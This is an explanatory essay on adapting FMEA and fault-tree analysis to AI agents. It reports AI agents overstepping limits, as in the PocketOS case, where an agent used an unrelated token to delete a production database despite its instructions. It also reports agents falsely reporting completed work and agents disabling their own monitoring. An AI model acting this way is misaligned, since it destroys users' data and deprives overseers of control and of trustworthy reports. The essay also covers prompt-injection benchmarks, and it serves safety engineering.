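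For programming tasks, they applied the formula to software tests, scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose an agent passes one test in 24 of 30 runs, an average score of 0.8. Its error of 0.2 is the sum of the squared bias, $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, and the variance, 0.16, so 80% of the error is variance. If the agent fails the test in all 30 runs, none of the error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions, and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

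The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Answers in the longer half varied more, although accuracy was about the same. This control is good but incomplete, because some questions may allow more plausible wrong answers after a long argument than after a short one, whatever model is answering.

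Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Their bias fell faster than their variance as model size increased.

Hägele and colleagues read the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure doesn't support this, because a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never erred. The test example above has the same problem. For a single pass-or-fail test, the variance share always equals the pass rate, so an agent that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99 for incoherence.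 RobertM also notes that larger Gemma 3 models became more consistent on four of five groups of questions.

Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a model whose errors are mostly variance would still be safer, because its unwanted behaviour would not keep serving the same goal. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent and the effect of length their most robust finding. They also say the method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't measure hidden goals well.

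RobertM is right that the measure is little help in judging how dangerous a very capable system would be. It is more useful for choosing a remedy, because repeated attempts reduce variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. An agent can draft a plan several times and compare the drafts, but it can't average repeated attempts at an action such as sending a payment. If it misreads the instruction the same way each time, the drafts will agree on the wrong plan and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

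### The failing part does its own diagnosis

When a valve sticks, a sensor or a technician usually finds the problem. In many agents, the model that made the mistake also reads the error message, diagnoses the problem and chooses the remedy. It may then report on its own work. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes only the first and last of five steps but reports all five as done.

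Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were of having succeeded. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On τ-bench, they also generally got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved at this, and some of the newest had become worse. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping its owner find the failures. If it succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence after every task, its owner still won't know which tasks to redo.

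Self-diagnosis also has benefits. A worn valve can't repair itself, but agents in the terminal study corrected errors in most of their successful runs.

### One update changes every copy

When a company updates a model, every agent that uses it can start behaving differently at once, possibly in the middle of a run, whereas replacing a valve changes only that valve. The update might fix one fault and introduce another. Copies of a model also tend to make the same errors, so ten agents running the same model provide less protection than ten independent safeguards would.

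Pan and colleagues count retraining the model, rewriting a policy and narrowing the agent's permissions all as repairs. Evidence gathered before a repair may no longer apply. For example, an operator may learn little from a month of good results if the agent received a new model yesterday. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. They apply the same rule to systems that change themselves, and treat each change such a system keeps as a new version.

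### An agent can act on its own safeguards

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) analyses a driverless factory vehicle whose navigation is expected to go wrong about once in ten years. Four safeguards are meant to prevent a collision when it does. The vehicle's own anomaly detector, a remote operator and a hard-wired emergency stop each fail one time in ten, and a separate laser-based system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, which meets the target of no more than one in 100,000 years.

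The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the navigation software if engineers trained both on similar data. If it always did, the estimate would rise to one collision in 100,000 years, leaving no margin.

Agents that work on computers may also be able to use their tools to access the safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Once an agent can change a safeguard's settings, the safeguard's past failure rate is weak evidence of how often it will fail in future.

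Pan and colleagues respond by separating instructions from permissions. They would write an agent's instructions as carefully as those for a junior operator, but restrict its access as they would an untrusted account's. Every action with an outside effect would pass through a control that the agent cannot alter or switch off.

### When a memory fault reaches an agent

Agents run on hardware, which can fail at random. For example, a stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Even this fits the standard's definitions poorly because, as Morgan (2018) argues in *Systematic and random error in systems*, the event is physically random but hardly counts as degradation.

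Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied how agents behave when memory faults corrupt their model. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, because modern graphics processors can correct one flipped bit but not two. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole run, while the harness and tools worked normally.

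The experiment covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs. More than 4,300 of the runs had a fault. The tasks came from HomeBench, where a model controls household devices; AgentDojo, where agents use tools while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read; and Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios in which an agent can choose a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B for comparison.

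Most faults did little damage. On HomeBench, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. When a fault did disrupt an AgentDojo run, the outcome depended on the kind of error:

| Model | Completed the task despite a malformed tool call | Completed the task despite endless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

After a malformed call, an agent could notice that nothing had changed, or compare its request with the tool's required format, and try again. In the other kind of error, which Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model. AgentDojo ended these runs because the output contained no action, so the zero recovery rate partly reflects this rule. A harness that retried might recover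 a few runs, although the weight would remain corrupted.

Averaged over the three tests, faults raised Qwen3.6's output by 38%. Runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase, and most of it was repetition that achieved nothing, though Rubey and colleagues present extra output as necessary for recovery.

After some faults, the model remained fluent and its actions were valid but wrong. In one example the agent misinterpreted a number, in another it changed a transaction without justification, and in a third it sent a warning to the wrong person. Someone reading a log of these cases would have little reason to suspect the memory. Rubey and colleagues don't say how common such cases were.

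On average, the faults had little effect on security, changing the success rate of planted instructions across AgentDojo by less than two percentage points for each model. The researchers then took one fault that had let an attack through and repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with the same corrupted weight. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in a set of tasks on the chat service Slack. The agent's success rate at its ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%, so the damaged model would have passed a routine performance test.

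In Agentic Misalignment, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6 but fell slightly for the other two models. Rubey and colleagues say separating such effects from normal variation between runs requires better statistics.

Although the replayed fault began as a random hardware failure, once it was in the weights it acted like a design fault in that one copy. An operator can still repair it easily by reloading the original weights, but when a fault comes from training, there is no correct copy to reload.

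### Has software always failed this way?

Arguably, none of this is new. Ordinary software has always failed systematically, and engineers have long known that they can't treat a program like a hardware component. Khlaaf makes a version of this argument and adds that the scale and unpredictability of learned models make hardware methods even less suitable for them.

The objection is right about two of the differences, which also appear in ordinary software. A payroll program can pay the wrong amount in a valid format, and a bad update can break every copy of a program overnight. Retraining makes the second problem worse because engineers can't read changed weights the way they can read a changed line of code.

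The other three differences survive, at least in part:

| Difference | Ordinary software | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on input and history | The same input and internal state usually give the same result | Identical runs can end differently, and rewording a request can change the result |
| Diagnosis and repair | Programmers write and test the recovery code in advance | The model that made the error often chooses the remedy during the run |
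| Access to safeguards | The program can reach them only through operations that somebody wrote into it | The agent can combine general tools in ways that nobody planned |

The difference in predictability is partly one of degree, since race conditions also make ordinary programs unpredictable. But a programmer who finds a race condition can correct the code, and in theory that failure never returns. When an agent misreads an instruction, there is no equivalent line of code to correct, and the engineer can't be sure that a fix will still work when the instruction is worded differently.

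The remaining differences between behavioural and component failures make an agent look more like a human operator than a program, since people also misread instructions, misdiagnose their own mistakes and switch off alarms. Bellay and colleagues match twelve well-known causes of human error in safety work to weaknesses in agents, pairing fatigue, for example, with having more context than the model can process. They recommend changing the system around the agent as well as training the agent, as safety engineers already do for people. The comparison has limits, because replacing the model behind a company's agents can give them all the same new misunderstanding overnight, which doesn't happen with human staff.

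Khlaaf's criticism of failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees is strongest where these methods rely on measured rates of random failure. Chambers adapts both methods for AI systems, adding failure modes such as misreading the surroundings and allowing for failures that occur together. An analyst can use the adapted methods to find causes and combinations of causes without relying on probability calculations that work for components such as valves. An analyst who does include a probability should state which version of the agent, which tasks and which permissions it applies to.

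## What does a failure mode and effects analysis find?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) finds ways that individual functions of a system can fail, and shows which of those failures would not be caught in time. It produces a table with one row for each failure mode, which engineers use to decide what to fix first.

### A military method for hardware

*75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates the method to 1949 but notes that published accounts disagree about both the year and the inventor. Training courses usually trace it to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 9 November 1949. In *History of FMEA*, an online forum thread, Jimmy123 asks whether anyone has seen the document.

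The US Department of Defense published a later version, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, in 1980. Engineers who follow it define the system, draw diagrams of its functions and list the ways each function could fail. They trace the effects of each failure on the item, the next larger part and the whole system. Then they classify the failure by its worst potential consequence, record how an operator would notice it and what would compensate for it, and propose changes to the design.

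The procedure includes a checklist to help engineers think of failure modes. A function may start too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop on time, stop partway through or produce degraded output. An agent can fail in all of these ways, but the checklist has no obvious place for output that looks normal but is false. The procedure also explicitly excludes software.

Engineers can start the analysis from a list of physical parts or functions. For an agent they have to start from functions, because nobody can identify which part of a language model performs a function such as checking stock levels.

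### An agent that handles orders overnight

Suppose a food wholesaler has an agent that works from evening to morning with nobody watching. It reads customers' orders, checks stock, buys from suppliers, releases deliveries to the warehouse and writes a report for the manager. This evening the manager has told it not to release one batch of biscuits, which may contain peanuts that the label doesn't mention. Five rows of an FMEA for this invented agent might look like this:

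| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Possible effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check stock | False belief about its environment | The agent takes an expected delivery date as proof that goods have arrived | The company promises goods it doesn't have | Warehouse staff find the shortage when they pack |
| Follow the manager's instructions | Requirement lost in a summary of the context | The harness shortens the record and drops the ban on the biscuits | A customer with an allergy eats peanuts | A warehouse scanner checks batch numbers against a recall list |
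| Buy from suppliers | Request repeated after a lost reply | The supplier accepts an order but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent orders again | The company pays for twice the stock, and some of it spoils | Accounts staff check invoices at the end of the month |
| Report on the night's work | False report of completion | The agent lists an order that it planned but never placed | Stock runs out because nobody knows to reorder | The manager reads the report |
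| Finish each order or hand it over | Endless waiting | A supplier doesn't answer, and nothing limits the wait | Deliveries leave a day late | The manager sees unfinished orders in the morning |

Filling in the last column already exposes a problem. The only control on a false report is a person who reads that report.

Many versions of the method then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely the cause is) and detection. The detection scale runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, so 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000:

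$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

All the scores below are illustrative, and nobody measured them.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of completion | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | The harness builds the report from suppliers' confirmations |
| Repeated request | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 | The harness labels each order so that the supplier can ignore a repeat |
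| False belief about stock | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 | The agent must read the warehouse's own count before promising goods |
| Lost requirement | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | The harness puts the manager's instructions, in full, into every input |
| Endless waiting | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 | The harness alerts a person after a set time |

### Why two scores of 60 can mean different things

The last two rows tie at 60 (10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 5 × 4), though one failure could kill a customer and the other delays some deliveries. A team that worked down the list by RPN would treat them as equally urgent and deal with spoiled stock before either.

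The mistake is multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 10 means "worse than 9", but the scale doesn't establish that a death is twice as bad as a failure that scores 5. Twenty-four combinations of the three scores multiply to 60.

The problem also appears in published work. Chambers scores four failure modes in an adapted FMEA of a driverless factory vehicle. Misreading the surroundings scores highest at 315, followed by contaminated training data at 216 and failure to settle on a path at 168. An attack that feeds false input to the sensors scores lowest at 160, even though it is the only mode with a severity of 10. It ranks last because its occurrence score is 2, but the likelihood of an attack is hard to know.

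In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook. Teams still give the three scores, but instead of multiplying them, they look up the combination in a table that assigns an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes decisions clearer and more consistent, because the people who wrote the table could consider what each combination means.

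The table can't correct a bad score, though. Priority also depends on occurrence and detection, so an optimistic guess about either can keep a failure with a severity of 10 from being rated High. Richard Harpster, commenting on Barsalou's article, calls the new handbook's method flawed and says the military cancelled its own 1980 standard in 1998 because it was ineffective.

The Department of Defense procedure was arguably safer than the RPN on this point. It sorts failures by their worst consequence into four categories, from catastrophic to minor, and engineers work first on eliminating the top two. The peanut row would come first no matter how rare the team thought that failure was. Putting severity first seems the better default for agents, because their failure rates change with each version of the model.

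### What analysts have found in machine learning systems

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees gave their first impressions of how FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) might apply to their work. They liked the structure that both methods would bring to reviews they often did ad hoc. Several doubted that they could list every failure mode, and one researcher said a large model is hard to divide into functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore". Interviewees also expected resistance from product teams, whose employers reward them for launching features.

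The next year, the same group tried both methods on a text-to-image generator. For *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such systems. The FMEA covered three stages and produced 22 failure modes for preparing the training data, 14 for combining the image model with its filters, and 11 for an artist's use of the finished tool. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

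Some of these failure modes were already well known, such as sexual content getting past a filter, but others were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words used mainly by particular social groups, so the finished tool would serve those groups badly. The analysts found this by asking how a language filter could fail, without knowing anything about the model's internal structure.

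STPA found the same fault in the filter and also found coordination failures between people, such as a safety team delivering its filtering requirements too late. The FMEA missed those because its rows listed data-processing steps, and none covered one team informing another. An analyst could add such a row, but only after thinking of communication as a function. Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

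Chambers concludes that most of the AI-related hazards in the factory vehicle came from its data and algorithms, and that these hazards often stay hidden until a serious incident. The study left out hardware faults, which partly explains the first conclusion. The UK's Health and Safety Executive funded the work but has not adopted it as policy, and Chambers calls it an initial step.

Software teams seldom do these analyses, partly because they take time. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to do much of the listing for an app that recommends walking trails. They chose a modified STPA over FMEA because STPA suits complex systems and includes human factors. From 20 groups of people the app might affect, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took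 a few minutes and cost less than \$2.

The 50 hazards included recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which a developer would want to know about, and the lack of a central dashboard. A person still had to decide which ones mattered. Language models are less helpful for scoring. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA* finds that the models estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people need to check their scores.

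The same review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), adds that sparse failure data limits these tools, especially for systems early in development.

### FMEAs of agents

Pan and colleagues published a general FMEA for AI systems that lists 12 failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. One row covers "zombie memory", in which an agent keeps reusing an outdated note. The warning sign is an unsupported claim that keeps coming back, and the controls include letting notes expire and rejecting any that contradict newer information. The table has no scores, which is reasonable because severity depends on what a particular agent can do.

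Lists of failure modes differ in what they leave out. Pan and colleagues' table omits endless waiting, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes infinite loops among six common classes of failure and recommends a hard limit on repetitions.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used FMEA's severity ratings to sort warnings from a running system. The agent checked the accounts of 120 fictional companies for unrecorded debts. For 100 of the companies, the researchers ran it once on clean documents and once on documents with one inserted error. Over the 220 runs, automatic monitors produced 10,453 warnings, each with a severity level. The system sent a person only the 243 warnings rated critical.

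This saved a great deal of reading, but 220 of the 243 arose because hidden files in the test setup made documents seem to be missing, which left 23. The monitors also responded the same way whether or not the documents contained an error, because the agent was applying an invoice template to every type of document, which hid the inserted errors.

The monitors flagged the template defect 10,057 times, but no warning went to a person because each was rated marginal. That rating makes sense for the defect's local effect, a misread field in one document, but it is far too low for the effect on the whole system, an audit that can't find errors. This is why the 1980 procedure has engineers trace effects at several levels. Fixing a severity level in advance for each type of warning skips that step.

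### Failures that happen together

Under the Department of Defense procedure, engineers treat each failure as the only one in the system. If nobody could detect the failure, they also consider what a second one would do. This adds a little work for a machine with good instruments, but many of an agent's failures are hard to detect, so engineers could have to consider second failures for most of the table. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five failure modes to 1,225 with 50.

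Some pairs of failure modes are more serious together than their separate rows in the table indicate. If the wholesaler's agent waits all night for a supplier and then reports the order as complete, the manager never sees the unfinished order that was supposed to reveal the problem. The detection score of 4 for endless waiting depends on the agent reporting the order's status accurately. Fault trees deal with such combinations directly.

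### A list that never ends

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to measure how incomplete a list of failure modes is. After $t$ test sessions, they ask how likely it is that the next one will fail in a new way:

$$R_t = P(\text{session } t+1 \text{ contains a kind of failure not yet seen})$$

They applied this to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and software grouped them into 538 categories. Every failure is new at the start, so $R_0$ equals the failure rate, about 0.15. After 3,000 sessions drawn at random from this collection, $R_t$ had fallen only to somewhat below 0.1. On average, testers needed 3,045 sessions before they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was under 10%.

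The number of categories depends on how finely the software divides them. Twelve broad categories would fill up much sooner than 538 narrow ones, but "unsafe action" suggests a less specific fix than "deletes the production database". The measure also ignores severity, and a failure too rare to appear in 3,000 sessions could still ruin the company.

Starting from functions makes the analysis finite, because the wholesaler can list everything it wants the agent to do. The list still misses actions outside those functions, such as renaming the account in the simulated company. An analyst can cover part of this gap by giving each permission its own row and asking what the worst use of it would be, and will often conclude that the permission should be removed.

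### Guessed and measured scores

Published scores for agents are mostly judgements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that its severity ratings are illustrative and that no data validates them. One of its four criteria for severity is how easily someone could detect the failure before it does harm, so a risk priority number (RPN) calculated from these ratings would count detection twice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row for a model that learns to trick its human reviewers during training. It rates the occurrence as "Low but non-zero", which may be the most anyone can say but can't be used to calculate an RPN.

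A small change in one estimated score can change the order in which failure modes are addressed. If the wholesaler's analyst trusted the invoice check a little more and lowered the detection score for repeated requests from 7 to 5, their RPN would fall from 168 to 120, below the RPN for the false belief about stock.

Detection is the easiest of the three scores to measure, because engineers can cause a failure on purpose and see whether anything catches it. The wholesaler could block the supplier's confirmation in 50 test orders and count the duplicates that staff find before the goods arrive. Even if staff found all 50, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Boston and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting errors into the accounts. With their monitors, those errors would get a detection score near 10, and a team that hadn't run the test could easily have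 guessed a much lower score.

Severity is harder to measure. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and rate every error from 0 to 10. This produces many ratings quickly, but the model can be wrong. It also rates what happened in a test, whereas analysts doing an FMEA rate the worst that could happen. For example, if an agent drops an instruction about biscuits, the error looks trivial in a run where nobody ordered biscuits, but it could matter in a run where someone did.

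### Cheap fixes

The wholesaler can still use the five fixes in its table despite these limits. Each fix changes ordinary software around the model and requires neither a new model nor a reliable estimate of probability. The analyst found them by going through the agent's functions and asking what would happen if each one failed. No RPN is needed to see that the harness should keep the manager's instructions out of the summary.

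The scores can then roughly track progress. If suppliers honour the labels on repeated orders, duplicates should become rare. Lowering the occurrence score from 4 to 1 would reduce that row's RPN from 168 to 42. A test that blocks confirmations could show whether the lower score is justified.

The timing of the analysis matters more than the precision of its scores. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 1980 that the method was criticized most for how little it had improved designs, mainly because engineers did the analysis too late or without enough contact with the designers. The analysis takes 10 to 12 hours for each part of a system, so a team has time to do it before giving an agent access to suppliers and payments.

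The team will also need to add rows as the agent runs. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. By that rule, a duplicate order needs a new row if the supplier ignores the labels. If the supplier honours them, a second duplicate suggests that the existing fix is broken.

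## What does a fault tree show?

A fault tree shows which combinations of events are enough to cause one particular loss. It can therefore connect failures that an FMEA lists in separate rows, such as the wholesaler's endless wait and false report.

### A method built for missiles

The US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman missile was to launch by accident. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with developing fault tree analysis in about 1961, and Bell published its study of the launch control system in September 1962. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, then required each Minuteman contractor to draw trees for its own equipment. The aims were to calculate the probability of an accidental or faulty launch, find the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend changes.

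The plan includes a sample tree with three branches for an accidental launch. In one, a fault in the chain of commands starts the launch sequence. In another, random failures open the silo and ignite the first stage without the sequence running. In the third, the sequence starts partway through, after random failures have completed the earlier steps. When a false command starts the sequence, the launch equipment works correctly but carries out an order nobody should have given, just as software tools do when an agent misuses them.

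The method spread slowly. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the handbook by Vesely and colleagues became the leading reference.

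### Events, gates and cut sets

The loss at the top of the tree is called the top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. Their examples range from the loss of a spacecraft and its crew to a car that doesn't start when the driver turns the key.

Below the top event, the analyst writes its causes and joins them with a gate. Under an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above, while under an AND gate, all of them must occur. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* recommends an OR gate if an event would cause the next higher event by itself. Otherwise, it tells the analyst to work out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the higher event, and to use an AND gate. Each branch continues down to a basic event, which needs no further explanation,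 or to an undeveloped event, which the analyst leaves unexplained because it matters little or nobody has the information.

Vesely and colleagues point out that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output, not causes of it. "Valve closed by human error" and "valve closed by hardware failure" are two ways for a valve to be closed. The inputs to an AND gate together cause the output. If an analyst finds a cause under an OR gate, an AND gate is probably missing. For example, "the agent deletes the database" doesn't belong directly under an OR gate for "the company loses its data", because the deletion causes that loss only if there is no other copy.

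A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. To find the minimal cut sets, analysts write the tree as algebra, with addition for OR and multiplication for AND, and then simplify. In one of the handbook's examples, a plant loses its on-site DC power if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Suppose the generators also share a fuel tank. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are generator breakdowns, $F$ is an empty tank and $B$ is a dead battery, then the top event is

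$$L=(G_1+F)(G_2+F)B = G_1G_2B + G_1FB + FG_2B + FFB$$

An empty tank is one event however often it appears, so $FF$ is just $F$. An empty tank and a dead battery are enough to cut the power, so the two terms that add a generator breakdown are redundant. That leaves two minimal cut sets, $\{F,B\}$ and $\{G_1,G_2,B\}$.

To calculate the probability of the top event, Reliabilityweb explains, an analyst combines the events within each minimal cut set as an AND and then combines the cut sets as an OR. For independent and fairly unlikely events, this means multiplying within each set and adding the results:

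$$P(L)\approx\sum_i\ \prod_{j\in C_i}p_j$$

Here $C_i$ is a minimal cut set and $p_j$ is the probability of a basic event. If each generator fails one time in ten, the tank is empty one time in a hundred, and the battery is dead one time in twenty, then each cut set has a probability of 0.0005 and the total is about 0.001. The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases where both sets occur.

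Without the algebra, an analyst could make the worse mistake of calculating the failure probability of each generator branch separately and then multiplying them. The result would be about 0.0006, which is 40% too low because it treats the shared tank as two independent tanks.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway.

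The founder, Jer Crane, gave the first detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an API token, a password that lets software give commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway didn't warn him.

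The agent then sent Railway a single delete command, which required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the command deleted those too. The newest copy that Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

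When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can make up an explanation afterwards. It is better evidence that the agent had the instruction, since Crane says the wording matches Cursor's documented rules and his own project's rules.

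Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's account on the deletion itself. The agent used an older route into Railway's systems that deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

The two accounts differ about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though the setup process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site.

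Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane had contacted lawyers by then and would have had good reason to object if records were still missing.

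### Drawing the tree

Suppose an analyst at PocketOS had drawn a tree before the accident, with the permanent loss of production data as the top event. Treating the backups as a single copy for now, it might look like this:

- Production data is permanently lost (AND)
  - The volume is gone (AND)
    - $A$: the agent calls the delete command
    - $K$: the token permits the deletion
    - $N$: no hold delays the deletion
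  - There is no usable backup (OR)
    - $V$: the backup is on the same volume
    - $O$: the backup is too old

In algebra, this is

$$L=AKN(V+O)=AKNV+AKNO$$

The minimal cut sets are $\{A,K,N,V\}$ and $\{A,K,N,O\}$, each containing four events. If the four events in a set were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all four occurring would be one in ten thousand.

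Most of these events weren't matters of chance on 24 April, however. Before the agent started its task, the powerful token was already in a file it could read, the older route already had no hold, and the backups were already on the volume. $K$, $N$ and $V$ therefore each had a probability of 1. If the agent had a probability $p$ of ordering the wrong deletion during a run, then

$$P(L)=p\times1\times1\times1=p$$

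The agent's choice was a single point of failure, an event that is enough by itself to cause the loss. The tree can show this with standard symbols. Vesely and colleagues use a house for a condition that normally holds and isn't a fault in itself, and a diamond for an undeveloped event. $K$, $N$ and $V$ would be houses, and $A$ would be a diamond because nobody can yet trace the model's choice to a cause inside it.

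Railway's systems also had to work for the deletion to succeed, but the analyst shouldn't add "the API is running" as a fifth event, because that would count the chance of an outage as a safeguard. In the Minuteman plan, Boeing told contractors to assume that any equipment needed to pass a fault along would work properly.

### What a hold is worth

Nobody has measured how often an agent like this one orders a wrong deletion. For illustration, suppose it happens once in 1,000 runs and that runs are independent. The chance of at least one loss in $n$ runs is

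$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Over 2,000 runs, the chance of at least one loss is 86%. If every deletion waits 48 hours and somebody cancels 95% of the wrong ones in time, the other 5% still go through. The chance of loss in each run then falls to one in 20,000, and the chance over 2,000 runs to 9.5%.

| Safeguards | Chance of loss per run | Chance of loss in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
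| An agent that makes a tenth as many wrong deletions | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| A hold that misses 5% of wrong deletions | 1 in 20,000 | 9.5% |
| The same hold, plus a separate backup that fails one time in ten | 1 in 200,000 | 1% |

On these figures, an imperfect hold helps more than a tenfold improvement in the agent. The hold is also ordinary software, so a provider can write and test it without knowing why the model tried to delete something.

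Measures for ranking the events in a tree can mislead analysts here. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a given event is certain, minus the top event's probability if the given event is impossible. It is 1 for the agent's choice and only 0.001 for the token. The measure gives the benefit of a small reduction in an event's probability, so analysts could wrongly conclude from these values that they should work on the model and ignore the token. PocketOS could have reduced the token's probability from 1 to 0 by replacing it with a narrower one, which would have removed the risk in this tree as completely as a perfect agent would.

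The chance that a condition such as a careless token is present also depends on how long it lasts. Boeing calls this the effective fault duration. The Minuteman plan counted 48 hours for a failure that normal maintenance detects and repairs, and the whole maintenance period for one that no monitoring could detect. If a company creates one overly powerful token a year and never checks, it will soon have one at all times. If it audits its tokens every 30 days, such a token lasts about 15 days on average, and $K$ falls from 1 to about 0.04.

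### Copies and causes missing from the tree

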